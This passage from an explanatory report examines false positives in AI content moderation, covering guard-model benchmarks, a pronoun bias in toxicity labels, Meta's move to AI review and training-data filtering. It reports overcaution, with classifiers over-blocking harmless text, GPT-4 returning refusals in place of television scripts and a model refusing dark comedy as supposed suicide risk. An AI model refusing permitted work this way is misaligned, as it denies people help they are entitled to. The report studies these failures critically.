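OLMo's weighted error is less than half of Gemma's, even though OLMo misses most of the harmful texts. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm (λ = 10), Gemma's weighted error rises to 0.296 and OLMo's to 0.364, so Gemma becomes the better choice. The two are equal when λ is about 7.1.

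In a set of 1,000 texts, of which 50 are harmful, Gemma would wrongly flag about 258 of the 950 benign texts and miss about 4 harmful ones. OLMo would wrongly flag about 93 and miss about 27. Gemma would therefore catch 23 more harmful texts than OLMo but raise 165 more false alarms, or about seven for each additional harmful text caught. If only 1% of texts were harmful, that ratio would rise to about 37 to one.

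Hu's comparison leaves out the option of using no filter. In that case FA is 0 and Miss is 1, so the weighted error is πλ. In the example where both mistakes count equally, that is 0.05, lower than for either model. At 5% prevalence, OLMo is worth using only if a miss is at least 4.1 times as bad as a false alarm, and Gemma is better than OLMo if a miss is more than 7.1 times as bad. GPT-4.1-mini makes both kinds of mistake less often than OLMo, and it is better than no filter once a miss is about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

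The formula also gives every miss the same weight. If one flag covers both insults and threats, a λ high enough for threats will favour a model that blocks a lot of harmless text, and a λ suited to insults will favour one that misses threats.

These calculations use error rates from Hu's benchmarks, some of which consist of deliberately difficult texts. A model would probably flag a smaller share of ordinary conversation, which would reduce the drawbacks of using it.

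### Guard models and harmless requests

On the six benchmarks used to test both groups, the guard models flagged between 4% and 19% of benign texts, while the general models averaged 33%. Llama-3.1-8B accounts for much of that difference. Without it, the general models average about 23%. OLMo, also a general model, flagged about 11% of benign texts, a smaller share than two of the guard models did.

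The guards' miss rates varied more. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful texts, partly because its policy covers only four kinds of harm and the benchmarks include many others. WildGuard had the best balance of the four guards, but its training data and Aegis's overlap with one of the benchmarks, which may have improved both guards' results.

*PGuard* (2026) describes a guard from Alibaba that reads the internal signals of the model it protects. The paper also compares several current guards on requests that shouldn't be blocked. Two of its tests, XSTest and OR-Bench, contain harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The other two use more ordinary requests. Alpaca is a collection of machine-written instructions, and WildChat contains real users' conversations with a chatbot. The table gives the percentage of prompts each guard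 flagged.

| Guard | XSTest | OR-Bench | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 12.9 | 7.7 | 0.4 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 10.5 | 4.5 | 0.4 | 10.0 |
| WildGuard-7B | 1.1 | 8.6 | 0.6 | 5.5 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 3.8 | 8.7 | 0.6 | 15.0 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 7.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 10.3 |
| PGuard (one version, on Qwen3-8B) | 10.1 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 7.4 |

These rates are far below Llama-3.1-8B's 97% on XSTest, but the ranking depends on the test. WildGuard did best on XSTest but was among the worst on OR-Bench. YuFeng-XGuard did best on OR-Bench but flagged seven times as many XSTest prompts as WildGuard. The underlying model can matter just as much. The version of PGuard in the table flagged 2.2% of OR-Bench prompts, while the same design built on the newer Qwen3.5-9B flagged 12.8%.

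The WildChat column comes closest to what an operator would see in practice, but its false-positive rates may be too high. *PGuard* counts all of this traffic as benign, although real users sometimes ask chatbots for harmful or abusive things, so some of the flags may be correct.

Strictness also affects the results. Qwen3Guard can label a text safe, unsafe or controversial, and the test used its strict mode, which treats controversial texts as unsafe. An operator that allows controversial texts would block fewer harmless ones but might miss more harmful ones.

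Waibl and colleagues tested the same model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, in the same strict mode on 300 clearly harmless requests and found no false positives. They had deliberately left out borderline cases. With a sample of 300, the true false-positive rate on similar requests could still be about 1%. The same guard's rate was 13% on the harder requests in XSTest, so a vendor could truthfully advertise either figure, depending on which test it cited.

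Some general models were nearly as accurate on these clearly benign texts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b flagged 0.3% of the requests and 0.2% of the answers, and GPT-5.2 flagged none of the answers. A much smaller general model, ministral-3b, flagged 1.7% of the requests but 6.9% of the answers. An operator using it to check a chatbot's output would block about one in 14 harmless answers.

For most of the guards in the *PGuard* comparison, checking responses produced fewer false positives than checking prompts. Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged 12.9% of the harmless XSTest prompts and 1.8% of the harmless responses. A response that explains how to close a frozen program makes clear what the prompt meant. PolyGuard was an exception, flagging 3.8% of the prompts and 21.8% of the responses.

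Operators can also use a fast guard to check everything and a slower, more thorough model to review whatever it flags. In one test, PGuard flagged 0.215% of Alpaca responses, and the second model reduced the share blocked to 0.056%, removing about three-quarters of the false positives. The second model reviews only what the guard flags, so it can't catch anything the guard misses.

### The word "you"

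Larger and newer language models have their own shortcuts. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) asked Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, to label 1.25 million news comments from the Civil Comments dataset, using the same question and definitions as the original crowdworkers. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters had called it toxic. By that standard, 7.6% of the comments were toxic, but Haiku flagged about 22%.

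Haiku's false positive rate increased with the number of times a comment said "you", "your" or a similar word. It flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments that contained no such word and 51% of those with four or more. The larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 17% and 52%. A single human rater, compared with the majority of the other raters, wrongly flagged 6% and 10%.

The pattern held among comments of similar length, so it isn't only a result of longer comments containing more of every word. It also held among comments in which no rater had found any toxicity, insult or other abuse, which suggests it doesn't arise only because people might say "you" more often when they are being rude. Among these comments, Haiku's false-positive rate rose from 8% with no second-person word to 43% with four or more.

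To test whether the word "you" itself caused the flags, Yue and Vance replaced it with "they" and made the matching changes to other words. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic but did not flag the version with "they". Among clearly non-toxic replies at least two levels down in a thread, the change cut Haiku's flag rate from 28.4% to 19.5% and Sonnet's from 33.6% to 21.9%. Changing "they" to "you" raised Haiku's rate on similar replies from 9.8% to 14.6%.

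The word "you" explains some of Haiku's over-flagging, but most of its disagreements with the crowd had another cause. When Yue and Vance rewrote every comment that said "you" in a sample of 60,668 comments, Haiku's false-positive rate fell from 18.8% to 15.8%.

The crowd's labels are also open to question. In one comment that no rater had called toxic, the writer told someone, "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child." Haiku flagged the original but accepted a version with "they" in place of "you". Many moderators would call the original an insult, and a policy against harassment can reasonably treat insulting someone directly more severely than insulting an absent person. So some of Haiku's supposed false positives are defensible, though its flag on the article recommendation isn't.

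Yue and Vance tested whether Haiku would do better if it could see what a comment was replying to, since the crowdworkers had rated each comment on its own. They measured how much Haiku exaggerated the increase in toxicity with each level of reply. The exaggeration was 1.29 percentage points per level when Haiku saw only the reply, and 1.59 when it also saw the comment above. When Haiku saw both comments, changing the pronouns in both removed only a quarter of the error, so it was evidently reacting to more than the pronouns.

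Human raters given the same information were more lenient. In a relabelled part of the dataset, raters who saw the comment above called 1.2% of the replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters. This contradicts the earlier finding that context leads people to judge more comments toxic, so the effect of context probably depends on the comments and the raters.

Changing how Haiku was prompted didn't reduce the exaggeration either. Telling the model that addressing someone isn't in itself toxic increased the exaggeration, and letting it reason at length before answering raised the figure from 1.24 to 2.07 points per level. Giving it eight labelled examples slightly improved its agreement with the crowd but also increased the exaggeration. An operator who chose a prompt by overall agreement could therefore pick one that over-flags replies more.

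When each of the seven language models in the study flagged about as many comments as the crowd did, its false-positive rate was 3.3 to 5.1 times as high for comments containing at least four second-person words as for comments containing none. The ratio for Detoxify, the older classifier, was 3.2, but its false-positive rate was only about three percentage points higher for comments that said "you". The difference was 16 points for Haiku when it flagged whatever it judged toxic.

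Haiku also over-flagged posts containing "you" on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia discussion pages, by 3 to 8 percentage points when Yue and Vance asked about the specific kind of abuse labelled in each source. In conversations between people and chatbots, a second-person word made no difference overall, though Haiku flagged turns with three or more of them more often than turns with none. Most harmless turns in those conversations address the other party, so a single "you" is weak evidence that a turn is hostile.

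The bias therefore matters most in comment sections, where it mainly affects people who reply to each other. Second-person words appeared in 23% of the non-toxic comments that opened a thread and in 61% of those six or more levels down. A newspaper that used Haiku's labels to block comments would remove more harmless replies than harmless standalone comments.

### How far the systems disagree

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems on about 1.3 million machine-assembled sentences. They combined the names of 125 groups with hateful, neutral and positive phrases, so that each group appeared in the same set of sentences. Four systems were general models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large. The other three were Perspective and the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral.

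The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service, partly because the systems used different scales. Perspective scored toxicity, while the general models rated hate speech from 1 to 10. The moderation services also have different thresholds for flagging text, which Fasching and Lelkes estimated at about 0.40 for OpenAI's and 0.63 for Mistral's. At those thresholds, a sentence scoring 0.5 on both would be flagged only by OpenAI's service.

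The positive sentences are a better test of over-blocking. Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs average scores below 0.02, but Perspective and Mistral's service averaged about 0.1. Perspective gave positive sentences about "stupid people" an average of 0.60, and Mistral's service averaged more than 0.1 for praise of blind people, Republicans and white-collar workers. These averages don't show how many sentences a service would block, although Fasching and Lelkes describe them as false-positive rates. An average of 0.1 could mean that every sentence scored 0.1 and passed, or that one in ten scored 1 and the rest scored 0.

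Some of the disagreements are about policy. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave them averages of 0.02 and 0.03. Mistral's scores would suit a platform that bans praise of hate groups, but they would be false positives on one that bans only attacks on protected groups.

The systems differed just as sharply on praise that contained a slur, as in "All [slur] are great people." For sentences with racial slurs, especially anti-Black ones, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.86 to nearly 1, while those of OpenAI's service ranged from 0.02 to 0.14. Claude treated the slur as hateful whatever came after it, while OpenAI's service gave more weight to the praise. Fasching and Lelkes regard such sentences as hidden hate speech, but they could also come from someone reclaiming the word, since the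 templates don't specify a speaker.

Fasching and Lelkes deliberately asked the general models to rate text for hate speech without defining the term, so each model applied its own interpretation. In a preliminary test of ten prompts, some with definitions, each model gave similar answers across prompts, although the models disagreed with one another. The test sentences were short and explicit, and real posts might produce less consistent answers. All four general models have since been superseded, so their specific scores are mainly of historical interest.

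More recent models also contradict themselves on difficult texts. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on judging tasks that included safety and toxicity. When the researchers repeated the question, added random characters to the instructions or changed the order of two opposing arguments, the models changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts. The researchers had selected texts on which the models were likely to be uncertain, so the rate for ordinary comments should be lower. The verdict on a borderline post may still depend on which run of the model checks it.

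### Meta's move to AI moderation

Meta is replacing human reviewers with language models on a very large scale. In May 2025, the company said these models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas, according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* reported that Meta would rely less on contractors such as Accenture and more on AI to find and remove posts that break its rules.

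By June, about half of Meta's review work had moved to AI. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, makes a different claim because it applies the 90% figure to staff rather than to review work.

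Meta bases its case on its own tests. In a statement quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the company said its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans, on average, when enforcing its rules, and find 10% more violations. If that is right, the systems make fewer wrongful removals and also miss fewer violations than human reviewers, which a different threshold alone couldn't achieve.

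But Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the AI has trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often removes posts that it shouldn't. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* reports earlier internal complaints that the models blocked or hid harmless content and that Meta was introducing them too fast. These accounts include no error rates. They come from unnamed employees, and Meta is cutting their colleagues' jobs, but such employees are well placed to notice the mistakes.

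Both accounts could be true, because an average can improve while some users' experience gets worse. Suppose human reviewers make the wrong decision in 10% of cases in every language, and 80% of cases are in English. If the AI gets 7% wrong in English and 15.5% wrong in other languages, its overall error rate is

0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 15.5% = 8.7%.

In this invented example, mistakes fall by 13% overall but rise by 55% for people who write in other languages. Separate false-positive rates for each language would show whether anything like this has happened.

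The 13% figure is also hard to interpret without the human reviewers' error rate. A fall from 10% to 8.7% would spare many more people than a fall from 1% to 0.87%. It is unclear which model the figure describes, because Meta gave the same two numbers in June and November, and heise reports that Meta had told employees to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark.

Replacing human reviewers with AI may make later mistakes harder to find. According to heise, Meta trained its systems partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals. With fewer reviewers, the company will have fewer new human decisions for training and checking the AI. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the Guardian's report that some teams have lost half or two-thirds of their staff.

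Heer also points out serious problems with human moderation, and quotes the journalist Charles Arthur on the trauma reviewers suffer from constantly viewing the worst material online. Meta could spare them by using AI for that material, and still have people make the final decision on a disputed joke or a quoted slur, where a mistaken removal is more likely and the reviewer is in less danger.

Meta says users can appeal decisions they think are wrong. Employees told the Guardian that getting a mistake corrected has become much harder, even for people who know someone at the company.

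## What happens when AI outputs and training data are scored

The tests so far mostly used comments, posts and requests written by people. Developers also run classifiers on a chatbot's answers, on the sentences used to grade its safety and on the web pages used to train the next model. Mistakes in filtering training data are the hardest to find, because nobody notices that a web page is missing.

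### Whose stories the filters block

In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) asked whose stories a filtered chatbot could not tell. They tested Perspective, Google's text moderation, OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard, and Claude with Anthropic's published sample moderation prompt. Four of their seven datasets contain about 544,000 comments, posts and template sentences. The other three contain about 24,000 texts chosen to resemble what people ask AI to write. These texts come from an OpenAI test set and summaries of films and television episodes, so people wrote most of them too.

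A film summary counted as acceptable if the film was rated PG-13 or milder, and an episode summary if the episode was rated TV-14 or milder. Summaries are usually tamer than the film or episode they describe, so few of the "acceptable" labels should be wrong.

The researchers then compared nine groups of texts, according to whom each text was about, using a suppression ratio:

suppression ratio = false-positive rate for texts about the group / false-positive rate for all texts.

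A ratio of 2 means a service wrongly flags acceptable texts about the group twice as often as acceptable texts in general. In the film, television and OpenAI material, Claude wrongly flagged 24.7% of the texts about men and about 8.3% of all texts, a ratio of about 3.

The table shows the ratios for the three services that return a yes-or-no flag. In each cell, the first number is for comments and the second for the film, television and OpenAI material.

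| Texts about | OpenAI | Llama Guard | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1.59 / 5.05 | 1.33 / 1.49 | 1.35 / 2.96 |
| Women | 1.65 / 2.95 | 1.41 / 0.51 | 1.47 / 1.46 |
| White people | 2.04 / 1.75 | 2.33 / 0.48 | 1.97 / 1.09 |
| Non-white people | 1.35 / 2.95 | 2.27 / 0.57 | 1.25 / 1.53 |
| Christians | 1.23 / 1.51 | 0.70 / 1.02 | 0.93 / 1.13 |
| Non-Christian religions | 2.19 / 4.35 | 2.05 / 2.35 | 1.80 / 2.26 |
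| Straight people | 1.01 / 1.98 | 1.02 / 0.82 | 0.65 / 0.71 |
| LGBT people | 1.35 / 1.64 | 1.42 / 0.98 | 0.92 / 1.32 |
| Disabled people | 0.72 / 2.88 | 0.64 / 0.56 | 0.92 / 1.28 |

(All nine ratios in a column can be above 1 because many texts are about none of the groups.)

Texts about non-Christian religions were wrongly flagged more often in all six comparisons, with ratios of at least 1.8. A regression that controlled for text length, source, slurs and other groups mentioned gave the same result. These texts had 3.1 times the odds of a false flag from OpenAI's service, 3.8 times from Claude and 5.4 times from Llama Guard.

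The pattern is less clear for the other groups. Comments about white people had higher ratios than comments about non-white people on all three services, and film and television texts about men had higher ratios than those about women. Mentioning almost any identity, not only a minority one, seems to raise the risk of a false flag, though Christians and straight people are partial exceptions.

For Perspective and Google, which return scores, Proebsting and colleagues divided a group's median score by the overall median. Perspective's worst ratio, for comments about LGBT people, was only 1.58, perhaps because Jigsaw has long worked on the problem. But a ratio of medians doesn't show how many texts a service would block, since both medians could be far below any threshold.

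### What the ratio leaves out

A classifier can have a high ratio and a low error rate. On template sentences such as "hug gay", OpenAI's flags had a ratio of 3.59 for LGBT people, but it wrongly flagged only 79 of about 7,400 harmless sentences, or 1%. In the film and television material, OpenAI's ratio for men was much higher than Claude's, but OpenAI wrongly flagged about 15% of the texts about men and Claude about 25%. An operator choosing between the two needs the rates as well as the ratios.

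One of the published rates must be wrong. The paper gives Claude's overall false-positive rate on comments as 60%, but with a ratio of 1.97, that would mean Claude wrongly flagged more than 100% of the comments about white people. Other counts in the paper suggest an overall rate of about 30%.

OpenAI's ratio of 5.05 for men is also partly due to combining datasets. Of the 784 texts about men, 714 came from the film summaries and OpenAI's test set. The highest ratio for any group was 1.64 in the film summaries and 4.22 in the test set. Combining these two datasets with many television summaries that OpenAI's service rarely flagged pushed the ratio for men above both figures.

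Proebsting and colleagues' films "about men" included those that Wikipedia lists as being about brothers, kings and princes, while their films "about women" were ones that pass the Bechdel test, in which two named women talk about something other than a man. Films about kings probably contain more battles. The researchers accept that they can't attribute the extra flags on these films to the group alone. The template sentences avoid this problem because only the name of the group changes. Every service still had a high ratio for at least one group on those sentences.

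### The wrong category depends on the group

Services that report categories were more likely to mistakenly flag texts about disabled people as self-harm, texts about LGBT people as sexual, and texts about non-Christian religions as hateful or violent. These errors follow familiar stereotypes, or at least reflect which words tend to appear together in the training data.

The stereotype explanation is weaker for sexual content, because the services also tended to flag texts about straight people as sexual. Proebsting and colleagues took their films about straight people from Wikipedia's list of American romantic comedies. A classifier that reacts to any mention of romance would flag texts about both groups without treating gay people differently. Some of Google's flags correctly identified the subject, such as "Health" for texts about disability and "Religion & Belief" for texts about non-Christian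 religions.

The category in which a classifier wrongly flags text determines how an operator can fix the error. A children's publisher that raises its self-harm threshold may stop blocking a story about a girl who uses a wheelchair, but not one about a boy with two fathers, which is more likely to be flagged as sexual. The category also determines how the operator responds to a flag. An app that answers every self-harm flag with a crisis line number would give that number to people who had only mentioned a disability.

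The researchers also read 50 mistakes per service from each group of datasets. Among the comments, political argument was the most common subject for every service except Perspective, appearing in 42 of OpenAI's 50 mistakes and 35 of Claude's. Claude's sample prompt may have contributed to its count because it bans harmful misinformation and conspiracy theories, which the people who labelled the comments for toxicity had not considered.

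For most services, mistakes on the film and television material mainly involved violence. But 34 of Llama Guard's 50 mistakes fitted none of the researchers' categories, and many of those texts seemed entirely harmless. Perspective's sample came from the acceptable texts it scored highest, and included a summary of an episode in which Peppa Pig and her brother dress up as their parents.

### Television scripts and therapy

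Some of the same researchers had earlier tested text that a model actually wrote. In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write scripts from 3,309 synopses of first-season episodes from 100 popular American television shows. They then ran the scripts through OpenAI's moderation service, which flagged 18.6% of GPT-3.5's scripts and 17.2% of GPT-4's. The service also flagged 69% of 81 real scripts from the same shows, including half of those for episodes rated TV-PG.

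Length may explain most of the gap between real and generated scripts. Real scripts averaged 11,728 words, while the chosen prompt produced about 576 in a pilot test, so real scripts had far more room to include a fight. The models may also have made the stories milder. Some of GPT-4's "scripts" were refusals, and changing the moderation threshold could not have fixed those.

Violence was the main reason for the flags. More than 45% of the scripts that GPT-3.5 wrote for *Daredevil*, *Game of Thrones* and three other shows violated OpenAI's standard. OpenAI's violence category covers any depiction of death or injury, so many of these flags were correct. They would count as over-blocking only in a product that allows ordinary television drama, as a screenwriting tool presumably would.

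OpenAI doesn't publish its thresholds, but Mahomed and colleagues estimated them by finding the highest score that was not flagged and the lowest that was. Proebsting's team later used the same method to estimate thresholds of 0.44 for harassment, 0.31 for threatening harassment and 0.58 for violence. OpenAI's service therefore flags a possible threat at a lower score than a possible insult. This is sensible if missing a threat is worse, though the same score may not mean the same thing in both categories.

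These models are old, and OpenAI has since replaced its moderation model. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence on whether moderation would stop a chatbot from discussing what people discuss in therapy. The study tested OpenAI's newer omni-moderation model, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 on 258 transcripts of counselling between humans. Omni-moderation flagged only 2% of the material and ShieldGemma 1%, so fears that they would block any talk of distress look exaggerated, at least for these transcripts.

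Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%, and about 90% of its flags were for "Specialized Advice", a category covering financial, medical and legal advice. The flags may be correct under the policy, but an operator of a therapy service would have to switch that category off because giving advice is part of a therapist's job.

However, the classifiers missed most of the therapists' replies that Kim and colleagues labelled harmful or inappropriate. Omni-moderation caught 9%, ShieldGemma 3% and Llama Guard 34%. Llama Guard's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on harmful and acceptable replies, was 0.509, which implies that it also flagged about 33% of the acceptable replies. It was therefore barely better than chance at distinguishing the two. A dismissive reply can hurt a client without any insult, threat or mention of self-harm, and none of these tools has a category for such replies.

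One comedian interviewed for *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024) said that a language model wouldn't write dark material because it seemed to treat the request as a sign of suicide risk. It's impossible to tell from this account whether a classifier or the model itself caused the refusal.

### How a classifier grades a model

In safety tests, a mistaken flag counts against the model. RealToxicityPrompts, described in the first section, has been the best-known test of this kind. A model continues each of the test's 100,000 half-sentences 25 times. Each continuation is 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and Perspective scores it for toxicity.

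The test reports two numbers. "Expected maximum toxicity" is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. "Probability of toxicity" is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores above 0.5.

Both numbers depend on the worst of 25 attempts, which magnifies false positives. If Perspective wrongly flags 2% of harmless continuations, the earlier formula for independent mistakes gives a 40% chance of at least one wrong flag in 25. A model that never wrote anything toxic would then have a "probability of toxicity" of 0.40. Mistakes probably cluster on certain prompts, though, which would lower the figure.

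Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, point out that 20-token continuations often give too little context for a judgement. The cut can also fall in the middle of a word, so "assistant" might end as "ass" and set off the classifier.

### When the score falls but the mistakes remain

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind tested what happens when developers lower these numbers. They trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They trained other versions after removing every page that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. They also tried a separate classifier that rejected toxic continuations, and a method that steers the model away from toxic text during generation.

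The methods greatly reduced toxicity as measured by Perspective. For harmless prompts, the probability of toxicity fell from 0.44 in the ordinary model to 0.17 with the strictest data filter, and to 0.01 with all three methods together.

The researchers then had at least three people rate the toxicity of each continuation. On average, the raters also found the treated models less toxic. But among the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, the raters considered a smaller share toxic as the treatment got stronger, and after the strongest treatments most were false positives.

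Perspective's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, falls as toxic text becomes rarer, even if the classifier itself doesn't change. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic continuations and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If detoxifying the model cuts the toxic continuations from 100 in 1,000 to 5, precision falls from 90% to 29%. A developer who keeps trying to lower the toxicity score will then mostly be removing harmless text.

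With the strictest training-data filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 for toxicity contained the word "gay". The identity-term bias that Jigsaw had found in the scoring of comments also affected the scoring of AI outputs.

Dialect had a similar effect. When the ordinary model continued tweets in African-American English, its probability of toxicity by Perspective's scores was 0.72, compared with 0.59 for tweets in English more typical of white users. Human raters found almost no difference, giving average toxicity ratings of 0.11 and 0.10. They rated only 100 samples for each, so they could have missed a small difference, but Perspective's gap of 0.13 was not small.

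### What the filtered model could no longer predict

The data filters also removed many pages. A threshold of 0.2 kept 85% of them, 0.1 kept 57%, and 0.05, which is far stricter than anything a comment section would use, kept only 22%. With the 0.05 filter, the model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

To see which groups filtering affected most, Welbl and colleagues measured loss, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. Filtering raised the loss on every kind of text they tried, but more for sentences about actresses than about actors, and more for text about minority ethnic groups than about European Americans. Among ethnic groups, the increase was largest for text about Hispanic Americans, which the ordinary model had predicted best. Loss also rose more for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets, and was already higher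 for them in the ordinary model.

The DeepMind team described this as consistent with a study by Xu and colleagues from the same year, which found that making models less toxic can amplify social biases and makes them worse at handling African-American English in particular. Xu's study is stronger evidence for the broader claim that toxicity classifiers can pass on their bias to a model than for any claim about what a data filter deletes, because the methods it examined included filtering a model's output. Later papers nonetheless often cite it as evidence about training data.

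Before DeepMind used C4, the dataset's creators had already applied a cruder filter, which deleted any page containing a word from a list of mostly sexual terms. According to Stranisci and colleagues' summary of a 2021 study by Dodge and colleagues, the list suppressed non-pornographic writing by queer people, sex educators and sex workers, along with innocent mentions of body parts. *Data Caricatures* (2025) cites the same study for the finding that the list disproportionately removed African-American English. Welbl's team, also citing Dodge, reports that the dialect made up 0.07% of C4's documents.

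### What newer work on filtering changes

All of that dates from 2021. Later studies suggest that toxicity filters may not be the main reason some groups are missing from training data.

In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to web pages that name people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database. They sorted the people into four groups by sex and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a label based on birthplace and ethnic minority status. For each group, the table shows the percentage of sentences naming its members that a filter removed.

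| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Small classifier trained on Jigsaw's data | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Quality filter modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Quality filter modelled on pages shared on Reddit | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

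The word list removed nearly twice as many sentences about women as about men. Perspective removed about one sentence in a thousand, at almost the same rate for all four groups. The quality filters, which keep pages that resemble a trusted source, removed far more sentences than any toxicity filter, and more about men than about women.

These results don't contradict Welbl's, because the people in Wikidata are mostly well known. Text about a famous novelist is unlikely to be in dialect or contain reclaimed slurs, and Perspective makes more of its mistakes on text that does. But the results show that a filter's reputation for bias doesn't reliably indicate how much text it deletes.

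*SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. For sentences containing each slang term, it compared how well a small open language model predicted them with the scores they got from the filters used on the model's training data. Toxicity scores had no significant relationship with the model's performance, but sentences that scored low on quality were harder for it to predict. The paper concludes that quality filters, not toxicity classifiers, may explain why such slang is under-represented. This is only a correlation, and badly written sentences are hard to predict whether or not a filter has removed others like them.

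Other work questions whether developers should remove toxic text at all. In experiments for *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), models trained on more toxic data were more toxic without further treatment, but less toxic once the researchers steered them away from toxicity after training. The benefit held only up to a certain share of toxic data. The researchers argue that a model that has learned about toxicity is easier to correct. Welbl's team had found a hint of this when a toxicity detector built on their filtered model worked slightly less well than one built on the ordinary model.

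If the finding holds for large models, it weakens the main argument for accepting a data filter's false positives, because a developer could keep the doubtful pages and deal with toxicity later. The paper calls its answer definitive, but that is a strong claim to base on one case study of one kind of harm. The paper also gives no reason to keep other harmful material, such as instructions for making weapons.

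The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues raises the older concern again. Among web sentences that at least one of four training-data filters had flagged, C4's word list had flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. On the same sentences, three guard models also flagged mentions of transgender people more often. Llama Guard's rates were 38.1% and 21.5%.

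Every sentence had already set off some filter, so these rates don't measure how often the systems would flag ordinary mentions of transgender people. Some results also seem to come from a few unusual websites. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions, a gap so extreme that many of the sentences may have come from similar pages.

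Individual mistakes found in the audit are easier to judge. For example, the toxicity classifier used for Dolma, an open collection of training data, flagged a sentence about how doctors scrape a wart to examine it. One annotator wanted to keep the sentence for the sake of people who have warts.

### When one tool filters, labels and grades

Hartmann and colleagues, in their paper on Perspective's closure, argue that such errors became hard to see because the same tool was used at every stage. Developers used Perspective to remove text before training. Researchers used its scores as labels for new classifiers and for methods of making models less toxic, then graded the results with Perspective or with benchmarks it had labelled. A classifier that had copied Perspective's mistakes would score well on such a test because the test contained the same mistakes.

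False positives can inflate a model's measured toxicity rate. Suppose a model writes 1,000 passages. Twenty are toxic, and a classifier flags them all. Another 50 are harmless passages that mention being gay, and the classifier wrongly flags 15 of them. The measured toxicity rate is 3.5%, although only 2% of the passages are toxic.

The developers now use the same classifier to filter the training data, and the filter deletes many harmless pages about gay people. The retrained model still writes 20 toxic passages, but only 10 that mention being gay, and the classifier flags 3 of those. The measured toxicity rate falls by a third, to 2.3%, although the model is exactly as toxic as before and now writes less about gay people.

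Parts of this argument have direct support. Welbl's team used Perspective both to filter training data and to grade the resulting model, and they chose it as the filter because it best matched the grader. Their human raters found false positives that the grades did not reveal. *IF-GUIDE*, the study mentioned in the first section, used Detoxify in both roles in one of its comparisons.

The claim that a self-reinforcing loop exists across the field is an inference. Hartmann and colleagues counted the papers that used Perspective to filter data and those that used it to grade models, but the counts don't show how often both happened to the same model. They say their case for the loop rests on qualitative evidence and a literature search. None of these studies followed an error through several generations of models to see whether it grows.

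Outsiders can't check whether developers filtered harmful text from the training data of today's leading models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found ten models, including Claude, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports mentioned no filtering strategy for harmful text. The developers may have used no such filter, or may have used one without describing it.

Welbl's raters saw the errors, so the claim that they are invisible is also too strong. The raters also found the treated models less toxic on average, which matched Perspective's scores. But raters can judge only what a model writes, not the passages about gay people that it no longer produces, so the DeepMind team also had to measure how well the model predicted text about different groups.

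Hartmann and colleagues propose keeping the measuring tool independent of whatever it measures, and using human labels where possible. Switching to a different classifier may not be enough, because different classifiers can share training data. Detoxify and Dolma's classifier were both trained on Jigsaw's data. Welbl's team rejected toxic output with a separate classifier to avoid filtering and grading with the same tool, but that classifier was also trained on Jigsaw's data.

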